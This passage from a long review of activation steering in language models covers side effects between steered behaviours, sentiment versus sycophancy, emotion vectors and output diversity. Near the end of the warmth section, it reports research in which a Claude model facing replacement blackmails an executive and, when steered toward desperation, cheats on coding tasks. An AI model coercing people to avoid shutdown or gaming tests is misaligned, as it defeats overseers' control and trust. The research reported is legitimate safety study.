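f̂ᵢ = σ( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is an adjustable offset, and σ sets negative values to zero. The sum over all the other words is the interference. The network gave words that occur together directions separated by small angles, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". Training preserved this useful interference between related words. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

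This network is far simpler than a language model, but language models show a similar geometry. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) computed directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard, in two Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They then steered single words along these directions. In one illustration, they push "piano" towards "beautiful" and ask the model whether it associates pianos more with "soft" or "hard". They changed the activations only at the steered word, so the steering could affect the answer only through the model's representation of that word. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two directions strongly predicted which way, and how far, steering on one scale shifted the model's answers on the other. They steered each scale both ways, which makes the result more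 relevant to suppression, although none of the scales was a harmful concept.

The spillover and the effect on the steered scale itself were both much smaller in the larger model. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, with no sign that its concepts are further apart.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate overlapping directions. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, however, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's feature-steering results on a Llama 3.1 model. An engineer who turns down a feature labelled "violence" could leave a near-duplicate active and still alter features for related concepts.

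### What later layers do to the change

Checking that the violence and mood directions are perpendicular at the steered layer doesn't rule out side effects in later layers, which take the altered activation as input. Their output depends on that input in complicated ways, but for a small change, their combined effect is close to multiplication by a matrix W. A change of −a v at the steered layer therefore becomes about −a Wv at a later layer, and a reading along direction r there changes by about −a r·(Wv), which can be large.

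Suppose thoroughness and admitting uncertainty have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the steered layer, so their cosine is zero. Suppose also that the layers between this one and a later one turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.3, 1), and that the later layer gets thoroughness from the first number and uncertainty from the second. Adding one unit of thoroughness at the steered layer then raises uncertainty by 0.5, while adding one unit of uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.3. Neither the size nor the sign of these effects can be predicted from the original two directions alone.

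Measurements confirm that a change made at one layer is altered as it passes through later layers. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), which steers one language model into several roles, compared the last token's activations with and without steering. They were about 12 degrees apart at the steered layer and more than 40 degrees apart at the final one. Part of that growth must be the intended effect, since steering has to change the final layer to change the output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained separate steering vectors for different layers to improve reasoning. Vectors at different layers worked about equally well, but when the change from an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to that layer's own vector. The two vectors improved the model in different ways, so they may well have different side effects.

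### Sixty-seven behaviours, steered one at a time

The most extensive measurement of side effects so far is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026). They listed 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, empathy, humour, writing tests for code, and strictness in refusing doubtful requests. They then steered three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards and away from one behaviour at a time, and measured changes in all the others.

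For each behaviour, they computed a direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt called for the behaviour and the other discouraged it. They used a direction for steering only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, which left 47 to 52 directions per model. They then found the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text did not degenerate. At each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts. The prompts came from six settings, such as coding, creative writing, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only where it could appear. This took about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on every behaviour, nearly always from 1 to 4.

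To estimate a side effect, Ong and colleagues plotted each prompt's scores against steering strength and fitted a straight line. They averaged the 96 slopes and multiplied the result by the width of the strength range to get the change in score from one end of the range to the other. Fitting a straight line makes sense only if suppressing a behaviour has the opposite effect of amplifying it, which was roughly true. A test for curvature rejected the line for 12% to 23% of the prompts examined, against the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was slight.

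The researchers tested more than 3,000 pairs of behaviours per model, so a conventional 5% significance threshold would flag over 150 pairs even if no side effects existed. They therefore controlled the false discovery rate, using a stricter threshold that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs to 5%. They also steered with random directions to see whether any disturbance at all would move the scores. At 7.5 times the normal strength, this moved them by about 0.007 points, although the check covered only six combinations and one random seed.

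| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of those effects, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs that affect each other with opposite signs | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variation explained by plain cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best similarity measure | 21.5% | 23% | 19% |

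Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. Most changes were modest, but a few exceeded one point. In the smallest model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points.

One pattern, based on how elaborate answers are, accounts for about 64% of the variance in these effects. Each steered behaviour has one number for how much it makes answers more elaborate, and each measured behaviour has one for how much its score rises with elaboration. Multiplying the two numbers approximately reproduces most of the large effects. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end of the pattern, and punchy copy and minimal answers are at the other. Response length accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects, so longer answers alone do not explain the pattern.

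Ong and colleagues ruled out that the pattern merely reflected overlap between the 67 definitions or a judge that gives elaborate answers high marks for everything. When they scored answers from the unsteered models, the leading pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers subtracted elaboration's contribution, so elaboration doesn't explain all of them.

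### Why similar directions do not predict the effects

In these experiments, no measure of similarity between a new steering vector and the direction of a behaviour engineers want to protect explained more than 23% of the variation in side effects. The best measure also differed between models, so an engineer would have to measure the side effects before knowing which one to use. Engineers often treat a low cosine between the two directions as a sign of safety, but the cosine with a model's refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the effect on refusal in any of the three models.

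Side effects can be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other. When the researchers split the prompts into random halves, both effects kept their signs in both halves at least 95% of the time.

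A similarity measure can't predict both effects when suppressing one concept strengthens another but suppressing the other weakens the first. The angle between their directions, v₁ and v₂, is the same in either order, so any rule based on it must give the same forecast for both effects and get one sign wrong. More elaborate measures fail for the same reason if swapping the two directions leaves the result unchanged.

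Asymmetry is only part of the explanation, because in roughly three quarters or more of the mutual pairs the two effects had the same sign. The size of an effect also depended far more on the behaviour being measured, which alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation, than on the behaviour being steered, which explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change easily whatever an engineer steers, and the angle between two directions doesn't measure how easily a behaviour changes.

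These results seem to conflict with those of Kozlowski and Boutyline, who found that cosines predicted spillover well, but the two experiments measured different things. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed one word's representation and measured the probability of the next word, on scales that are close in meaning. Ong and colleagues steered every token and scored whole answers. By the end of an answer, later layers and the model's own earlier words have had many chances to alter the effect. Overlap may predict the immediate effect of a change much better than its effect on the finished answer.

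### Forecasting the effects without steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects from unsteered text alone. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and recorded the activations at the layer where they would steer and at another four or five layers later. From these they estimated a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a probe for each behaviour, a direction r at the later layer whose dot product with the activation estimates the judge's score. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

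rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

This is the earlier formula for the effect of later layers, with W estimated from data. It can predict asymmetric effects because it uses the steering vector for the steered behaviour and the probe for the measured one, so swapping the behaviours gives a different number.

Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest in each model, it forecast the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71%, in the order of the table above. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine was right for 66%, 75% and 67%, and on matched cases the differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from chance. The method has a clearer advantage over cosine in ranking which behaviours will rise most and which will fall most. For newly steered behaviours, its rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.35 and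 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. The method also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector. It is worse at finding the largest effects than a simple list of the behaviours that usually move most, but making that list requires steering the model first.

The probes seem to be the weak point. When the researchers steered the model and applied the probes to the measured change in activations, the rank correlations were only 0.33 to 0.45. The probes were trained on ordinary text, which may not produce activations like those of a steered model.

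These results all come from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The scores come from a judge model. A second judge from another developer agreed closely with it on a subset of answers (rank correlation 0.93), but two judge models can share a mistake. The human check was weak. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 prominent behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but started from ratings drafted by a language model. Agreement reached the standard set in advance for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. The 67 behaviours leave out sentiment, flattery and toxicity. The results show that side effects are common in steering, but they do not cover the publisher's case.

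### The data, the model or the method

One explanation for entanglement is that models learn it from data that reflects people's own associations. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared the angles between 28 scales in a Gemma model with a survey in which people rated words on the same scales. The cosines between scales in the model correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between scales in the survey. For example, if people who call something soft also tend to call it kind, the model's directions for "soft" and "kind" overlap. When the researchers applied a transformation that removes such overlaps, the match between the model's associations and people's ratings fell by about 20%. On this view, the overlap is part of what the words mean, and a model without it would represent them less accurately.

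In small artificial models, too, strong correlations in the data largely determined which features overlapped. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained sets of ten models from different random starting points and compared the angles between the same features in each. The average correlation of these angles between models was 0.17 to 0.18 when the features were uncorrelated in the data, and 0.80 to 0.92 when all the features were correlated.

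Correlations in the training data can't explain everything that Ong and colleagues found, because a correlation is symmetric, as an angle is. If thorough answers admit uncertainty more often than average, then answers that admit uncertainty are also more thorough than average. A model that only followed these correlations would not produce effects with opposite signs.

Those effects are the best evidence that the cause lies in the model. The layers after the steered one can turn one behaviour into another without doing the reverse, as in the example with W. Limited space also matters. Prieto and colleagues found that the overlaps between related words faded as they gave their network more dimensions, and that the directions became perpendicular once there were enough. In the artificial models, the overlaps between uncorrelated features depended on the random starting point, so two models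 trained on identical data could have different side effects. Ong and colleagues found that the behaviours with the most side effects differed among their three models, but these models also had different training data. The similarity between two behaviours' written definitions barely predicted the effects, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. Most of the evidence on limited space comes from networks that are tiny compared with language models.

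Some experiments isolate the effect of the method by holding the model and its training fixed. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) changed only the activations used to build the steering vectors and kept the way of adding them to the model the same. Steering succeeded about 20% of the time with vectors averaged over finished answers that showed the target behaviour, and 48% of the time with vectors taken from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before any answer had begun. Even the more successful vectors contained traces of chat formatting and of the user's question. When Xenos and colleagues changed only the examples, the steering score fell by almost half.

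The method may also have produced the elaboration pattern. The pattern was strong under steering but weak in ordinary answers from the same models, so the models don't normally vary much in this way. Ong and colleagues built their vectors from prompts that call for a behaviour and prompts that discourage it. If the first kind generally invites a fuller answer, nearly every vector would contain some elaboration, much as the publisher's violence vector contains some gloom. Nobody has tested this by rebuilding the vectors from prompts balanced for elaboration. Side effects also occur without steering vectors. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet to oppose abortion, its answers on immigration shifted as well.

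Of the three explanations, the method has the most direct support, because researchers have changed it alone and seen the results change. It is also the easiest for a developer to act on. The publisher's engineers could collect violent and peaceful examples with the same average mood, recompute the direction and ask the model for the lemon cake recipe again. If the recipe is no longer unusually cheerful, the original examples caused the problem. If it is still too cheerful, the likely causes are overlapping directions or later layers. The overlap may come from real correlations between violence and gloom in the training text, but the change to the recipe would still go beyond suppressing violence.

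## Sentiment, tone and flattery

A model can be too cheerful in several ways. In a lemon cake recipe, it might describe the lemons in glowing words, reassure a nervous baker, praise the baker's talent, or agree that salt can replace the sugar, though only the last would spoil the cake. Suppressing a concept could change any one of these behaviors without changing the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

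### One message, five replies

Suppose a writer sends the publisher's model this message: "I've finished my first story, about a whale that rescues a sailor. I explain that whales are mammals and that they breathe through gills. Is it ready to send out?" Whales are mammals, but they breathe with lungs, not gills. Each reply below has one of the five properties and as little as possible of the other four.

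| Property | Reply |
|---|---|
| Positive wording | "A whale surfacing in the morning sun is a glorious, joyful sight." |
| Warmth | "Sending out a first story takes nerve, and I'll go through it with you." |
| Praise | "This is the best sea story anyone has written." |
| Agreement with a true claim | "Yes, whales are mammals." |
| Agreement with a false claim | "Yes, whales breathe through gills." |

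A program that scores sentiment from a list of positive and negative words would rate the glorious whale highly. It would also give the two agreements about the same score, although one is correct and the other is a mistake that will embarrass the writer.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear without good reason. The praise is sycophantic because the model hasn't seen the story, and so is the agreement about gills. The warm reply isn't necessarily sycophantic, since it could go on to correct the mistake. Sycophantic replies can also be negative in tone. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 420 prompts with one principled and one sycophantic reply. In one example, a user who has been treated badly concludes that all people are selfish, and the sycophantic reply agrees that people can be incredibly self-centred. That reply would get a negative sentiment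 score, so neither a low score nor a high one establishes whether a reply is sycophantic.

### Toxicity and sentiment

Toxic text tends to be negative, so a steering vector for one property may also change the other. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, looked for such links in summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used the difference-of-averages method to build vectors for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, and steered thirteen open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In Qwen3-32B, adding toxicity also made the summaries more negative, but steering sentiment did not significantly change toxicity. Otherwise, steering one property generally did not affect the others until the steering was strong enough to damage the text.

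This one-way link resembles the asymmetric effects that Ong and colleagues measured, but it may have a simpler cause. The unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity, and the models were hard to steer toward it, probably because of their safety training. In Llama 3.1 8B, even the toxicity vector had no effect at strengths below 2, so we would hardly expect a sentiment vector to do more. The drop in sentiment may also come partly from the scoring, because a sentiment classifier counts insults as negative wording. Sentiment scores again changed with toxicity when Braun and colleagues prompted for toxic or non-toxic summaries instead of steering, and they gave the same explanation.

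If a developer subtracted the toxicity vector, every summary would probably become more positive in tone. The vector was built from pairs of passages, each setting a hostile or offensive passage against one that conveyed the same information in a neutral or constructive way, and the hostile passages were almost certainly more negative on average. The summaries would make a clean test of this because, like the lemon cake recipe, they contain almost no toxicity.

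Braun and colleagues tested negative strengths, but they describe the link with sentiment only for added toxicity. None of the other studies of tone and flattery discussed below reports how suppressing a harmful concept changes sentiment on unrelated prompts, which the publisher would need to know.

Steering sentiment can change facts as well as wording. One of the news articles was about the airline Finnair, which had been criticized for saying that it did not fly over Ukraine when it did. The unsteered summary from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, included the criticism and the airline's retreat. When the researchers added positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the summary instead described Finnair as being praised for reassuring its passengers. Sentiment vectors led to invented facts more often than readability vectors did, and larger models withstood strong steering better. If a violence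 vector carries some unwanted positivity, it could therefore change what happens in a story.

### Valence, arousal and refusal

Psychologists often describe moods on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Anger and joy are both high in arousal but have opposite valence. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for these scales inside Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. From a collection of about 211,000 texts labelled with 27 emotions, they computed one vector per emotion, subtracting the average activation for neutral texts. They also asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words from −1 to 1. To find the direction that best matched the ratings, they chose the weights β that minimise

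|Zβ − y|² + λ|β|²

Each row of Z gives one emotion's position along the main axes of variation among the 27 vectors, y holds the ratings, and λ sets a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting. The researchers fitted the valence and arousal directions separately, then made them perpendicular.

The valence and arousal directions were tested on 130 emotionally neutral prompts, which asked for facts or for the continuation of a story. Steering Llama along the valence direction raised or lowered a classifier's valence rating by about 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering arousal changed how excited the text was but had almost no effect on its sentiment, so a sentiment score would not detect that the text had become much calmer or more agitated. Steering valence either way raised arousal, because very pleasant and very unpleasant writing are both more intense than neutral writing.

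Mood also affected how often the models refused harmful requests. At a strength of 0.10, lowering arousal raised Llama's refusal rate from 86.5% to 90%, and raising arousal reduced it to 82.5%. At 0.30, the rate was 93.5% with lowered arousal and 59.5% with raised arousal. Random directions changed refusal by at most about 3 points. Stronger steering had larger effects, but at 0.45 between 29% and 71% of the outputs degenerated, so those results are weak evidence about mood. Qwen3-14B gives cleaner evidence because fewer than 1% of its outputs degenerated at any strength tested. Its refusal rate rose from 89.5% to 95.5% with the lowest arousal and fell to 67% with the highest.

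Arousal affected sycophancy in the opposite direction from refusal. On multiple-choice political questions, Llama agreed with the user's stated opinion 78% of the time. This fell to 61% when arousal was lowered and rose to 84% when it was raised. Valence had less consistent effects. Lowering it cut agreement on the political questions to 47%, but in a survey about language-technology research, both raising and lowering it reduced agreement.

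Sun and colleagues trace the link between mood and refusal to individual words. Llama's refusals usually begin with "I can't", while compliant answers often begin with "Here" or "Yes". In the model's output layer, the typical refusal words lie slightly towards the unpleasant, calm side, and the typical compliance words lie towards the pleasant side, so a shift in mood changes which opening is more likely. When the researchers held the scores of 21 of these words at their values from the start of the answer, without any mood steering, refusals dropped from 86.5% to 26%. Doing the same with 21 random tokens had no effect. Refusal therefore depends on these words, although mood may also affect it in other ways.

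If the examples used to build a violence-suppressing vector are gloomy, the vector could also have a mood component. Suppressing violence with it could then make the text more pleasant, which might make the model slightly more willing to comply with a harmful request. But Sun and colleagues measured how steering mood affects refusal, not how suppressing violence affects mood. Side effects are often asymmetric, so their result can't be assumed to hold in reverse.

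### Concise but less expert

Tone also includes qualities such as politeness and authority. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, studied twelve style words common in research on conversational agents. They instructed GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to be, for example, concise. A judge model then compared each reply with one written without a style instruction and picked which showed each of the twelve styles more strongly. If an instruction had no effect on a style, the instructed reply would be picked about half the time.

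Replies written under the instruction to be concise won 25.6% of the comparisons for expertise and 23.2% for helpfulness. An instruction to be efficient had a milder effect, and those replies won 37.8% and 33.8%. Both instructions suppress length, so they are closer to the publisher's case than a request to be friendly, although long-windedness is not a harmful concept.

Length probably explains much of the loss. Replies written under instructions to be detailed, outgoing or expert were usually longer than the neutral ones, so either showing expertise takes more words or the judge scores longer replies as more expert. Comparing the concise replies with neutral ones that happened to be short would show how much of the loss is unavoidable. Some other side effects have no obvious link to length. For example, when the researchers asked Qwen3-8B to be engaging in everyday conversation, its replies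 became less impartial.

Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost style by asking for both styles at once. The table gives win rates against neutral replies for five pairs of styles, first with the original instruction and then with the instruction that asks for both styles.

| Instruction and model | Style it weakened | Win rate for the instructed style | Win rate for the weakened style |
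|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, Llama | Expert | 81.2% → 48.2% | 28.1% → 70.9% |
| Efficient, Llama | Helpful | 53.2% → 39.4% | 29.1% → 94.5% |
| Curious, Llama | Empathetic | 82.2% → 93.4% | 43.8% → 87.8% |
| Engaging, Qwen | Impartial | 98.2% → 99.0% | 30.4% → 48.4% |
| Polite, Qwen | Efficient | 69.7% → 98.3% | 44.0% → 64.1% |

In these figures, restoring a suppressed style weakened the intended one only with the two instructions that ask for brevity. In the other three pairs, the intended style held steady or became stronger. Adding a steering vector for the missing style, instead of a second instruction, gave a similar pattern and reduced conciseness even more in the first pair. The researchers conclude that restoring a suppressed style often weakens the intended one, but the results seem to show a much narrower conflict, between brevity and styles that take more words.

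### Warmth and harshness

The clearest evidence that warmth and flattery can increase or decrease together comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that newer models have since replaced. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the contamination that plain averages pick up. They measured steering strength as a fraction of an activation's typical length, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector a tenth as long.

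The researchers tested flattery in conversations where the model could hold its position or give way to the user. They scored the replies for sycophancy and for harshness, meaning unnecessary criticism or negativity. Adding the happy, loving or calm vector increased sycophancy. Subtracting any of the three reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Adding the desperate, angry or afraid vector also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

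In one conversation, a user claims to have painted a flood six months before it happened and is now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model doubted the claim politely, asked how many paintings had not come true, and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. With the loving vector added at 0.1, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes instead. With the loving vector subtracted, it raised much the same doubts as the unsteered model, but more bluntly. With the calm vector subtracted, it swore, told the user they were having a breakdown, and ordered them to see a psychiatrist.

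The loving reply combined positive wording, warmth, praise and support for a false belief. The unsteered reply was somewhat warm but still disagreed with the user, so warmth doesn't have to bring agreement. In this conversation, subtracting the loving vector made the reply colder without making it more honest, since the model already disagreed without steering.

None of this suppressed a harmful concept in the publisher's sense, but some of the same researchers' other tests show what can happen when an engineer suppresses an unpleasant emotion. In one scenario, the model acts as an email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of the runs. Subtracting the desperate vector at a strength of 0.05 reduced this to zero. An engineer might subtract the nervous vector to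 make the assistant less anxious, but doing so unexpectedly made blackmail more common. The model's reasoning also became confident and showed few moral doubts.

The wording of a reply may not reveal that steering has changed the model's behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Increasing the steering strength along the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In the transcript they present with desperation added, the model cheats in an even tone, so a sentiment score would not have detected the difference.

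They also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that trains a text predictor to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Post-training made vectors for subdued emotions such as gloomy, brooding and reflective more active just before a reply, and vectors for playful, enthusiastic and spiteful less active. The changes on neutral questions closely matched those on emotionally charged ones, with a correlation of 0.90, so post-training had shifted these activations generally.

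That shift contrasts with the cheerfulness of the publisher's model. The comparison comes close to measuring mood on unrelated prompts, but it measures activations rather than the mood of finished answers. Post-training also has many aims, so the comparison can't show whether avoiding harm, discouraging flattery or something else caused the shift.

### Agreeing with what is true

An engineer can also suppress flattery directly, by comparing activations from agreeing and disagreeing answers and steering towards disagreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether a model steered this way still agrees when it should. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks the Earth is flat in one conversation and round in another. Other topics were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs. The prompt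 asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation.

Testing a model with users on both sides of a question helps distinguish flattery from agreement that reflects a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time when users said books are better than films, but it usually disagreed when they preferred films, so it had a stable preference for books. On seven topics, including cats and dogs, it agreed with most users whichever side they took.

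At the main steering strength, agreement on those seven topics fell by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. Agreement with true factual statements fell by 14% for those that started at a similar rate, and by 20% across all the topics with a clear scientific answer. For example, the model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round and that the moon landing happened. A test that used only the false statements would have missed this drop, because the model almost never agreed with them even before steering. All of the lost agreement with true statements is an off-target effect, since removing flattery gives the model no reason to dispute facts.

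Even the larger fall is not a clear success, because on matters of taste the steered model usually disagreed both with people who preferred cats and with people who preferred dogs. It had gone from agreeing automatically to disagreeing almost automatically. As with the duel, someone has to decide what the model should say instead, perhaps that it has no preference.

The side effect was also larger where there was less flattery to remove. When Buchan dropped the friendly role and asked neutrally whether the model agreed, it agreed on the sycophantic topics 5% of the time before any steering. Steering at half the main strength then cut agreement with true facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% reduction at the same strength with the friendly prompt. Steering tuned on friendly conversations could therefore do more damage in plain question answering.

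In the model's activations, flattering and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. As in Ong and colleagues' experiments, geometry at the steered layer did not explain the difference in steering's effects. The model's unsteered behaviour predicted the effects better. The more consistently it agreed with both sides of a topic, the more steering reduced its agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones.

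Buchan suppressed an unwanted behaviour, so this experiment is more relevant to harm suppression than experiments that steer emotions. But it is a case study of one small model. In Mistral-7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too small a drop to test the method's side effects properly.

### Hedging in place of flattery

Suppressing open flattery might also leave a subtler kind behind. Pandey and colleagues distinguish four types of failure in their benchmark. In hedged sycophancy, the model avoids disagreeing by being cautious or vague, and in emotional framing, it puts reassurance ahead of analysis. With a tone penalty, it passes over a better answer for being blunt, and with fluency bias, it favours a polished but shallow one.

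One study steered Qwen2.5-7B with the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect choices, and tested it on 45 new prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.67% to a reported 75.76%, but the share of failures that were hedged sycophancy also rose, from 26.67% to 63.64%. These percentages are based on very small counts.

| Type of failure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
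| Emotional framing | 7 | 2 |
| Hedged sycophancy | 4 | 7 |
| Tone penalty | 3 | 2 |
| Fluency bias | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

The reported accuracy doesn't quite fit, since 34 correct answers out of 45 would be 75.56%. More importantly, the apparent surge in hedging is only three extra failures. If we treat the two sets of failures as independent, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the change in share, so chance could easily produce such a change.

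The labels are another weakness. In the benchmark's usual procedure, the model under test classifies its own failures, so steering could alter the labels as well as the choices. The model also picked between two ready-made answers instead of writing its own, and picking a hedged answer more often doesn't show that it would write one.

A fault's share of all failures can be misleading, because it can fall while the fault becomes more common. Gemma 2 27B, an older open model, failed on 5 of 75 prompts, and 3 of those failures were hedged. Pandey and colleagues therefore gave it a long instruction to penalise evasive answers and reward conviction. Hedged failures rose to 8, but their share fell from 60% to 28% because total failures rose to 29. Tone penalties also rose, from 1 to 15.

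### One effect or several

Some results, especially those on calm, are hard to reconcile with the idea that "sycophantic positivity" is a single trait, in which positive wording, warmth, praise and false agreement rise and fall together. Adding the calm vector to Claude increased sycophancy, but lowering arousal in Llama reduced it, even though low arousal is what separates calm from excitement. Adding the loving vector to Claude did produce roughly the combination expected of a single trait.

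The two emotion studies may have steered different things. Calm is pleasant as well as quiet, so the calm vector may also raise valence. The studies also measured different things. Sofroniew and colleagues scored written replies, in which flattery can appear as tenderness towards someone with an improbable belief. Sun and colleagues counted multiple-choice answers that matched the user's opinion, and these have no tone. A model could use gentler wording while choosing the user's opinion less often, and each study would measure only one of these changes.

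Violent scenes are full of anger and fear, which are unpleasant and high in arousal. A vector built from such scenes may contain both the unpleasantness and the arousal, and subtracting it would then make the text calmer. The Claude results suggest that the publisher's model would flatter its users more, while the arousal results in Llama suggest that it would flatter them less and refuse more often. Neither study suppressed violence, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

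The publisher's engineers could send the message about the whale to both the original and the steered model, and check the replies for each of the five properties. If the steered model is more cheerful but still corrects the mistake about gills, the suppression has changed its tone but not its honesty. If it replies in a sober tone but doesn't correct the mistake when the original did, the side effect is more serious, and a sentiment score would not show it.

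## Diversity in text and images

Checking replies one at a time can't show whether they all resemble each other. If the publisher orders twenty sea stories and every one ends with a picnic, each may be a good story with no violence in it, and only someone who reads several will notice the repeated ending.

### Within a prompt, across prompts and among people

Diversity is how much outputs differ from one another. We can measure it within a prompt, by sending the same request many times and comparing the answers, or across prompts, by comparing the answers to different requests. The two measurements can give different results. A model might write nearly the same burglary story every time but a quite different story when the subject is a shipwreck. Another might choose among the same five endings whatever the subject, so its endings vary within a prompt but repeat across prompts.

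Diversity also depends on which people appear. If every pictured doctor is a young man, a general measure of variety can miss this because the pose, lighting and background still differ. Generated text can have the same problem. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model, for a love story about a nurse. Unless the opening marked the nurse as male, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Openings with a male nurse led to more same-sex couples. However, even when the text already read "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes contrived a story in which the nurse was a woman. Rios-Sialer argues that a measure of diversity is meaningless until somebody decides which differences matter.

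### Counting meanings

Counting distinct words misses an idea repeated in new wording, so semantic entropy first sorts the outputs into groups with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of outputs in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is zero if every output means the same thing. It grows as the outputs fall into more groups with different meanings, and as those groups become more equal in size. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of meanings, which is the number of equally common meanings that would have the same entropy.

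Suppose we give the publisher's model the prompt "A sailor comes home after ten years" many times and sort the stories by how they end.

| | Reunion | New voyage | Funeral | Duel | Entropy | Effective number of endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| After ideal removal of violence | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| Steered model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 | 1.4 |

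Any method that suppresses violence will remove the duels, so a loss of about one effective ending is unavoidable, as is part of the rise in cheerfulness. The steered model lost a further 1.4 effective endings, including the funerals, which contained no violence.

Ideal removal always shortens the list of possible endings, but it doesn't always lower the entropy. If 70% of the original stories had ended in a duel and 10% in each of the three other ways, the entropy would have risen from 0.94 to 1.10, because most of the original stories would have had the same ending. So if entropy doesn't change after a developer suppresses a very common concept, the remaining outputs may have become less varied.

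The result also depends on how we define the groups. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had a judge model label each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name. They computed the entropy of each attribute and averaged the eight values.

### Refusals that begin alike

Safety-trained chat models can lose more variety than they need to. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two small models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening in each set appeared in about 1% of replies to harmless instructions and over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

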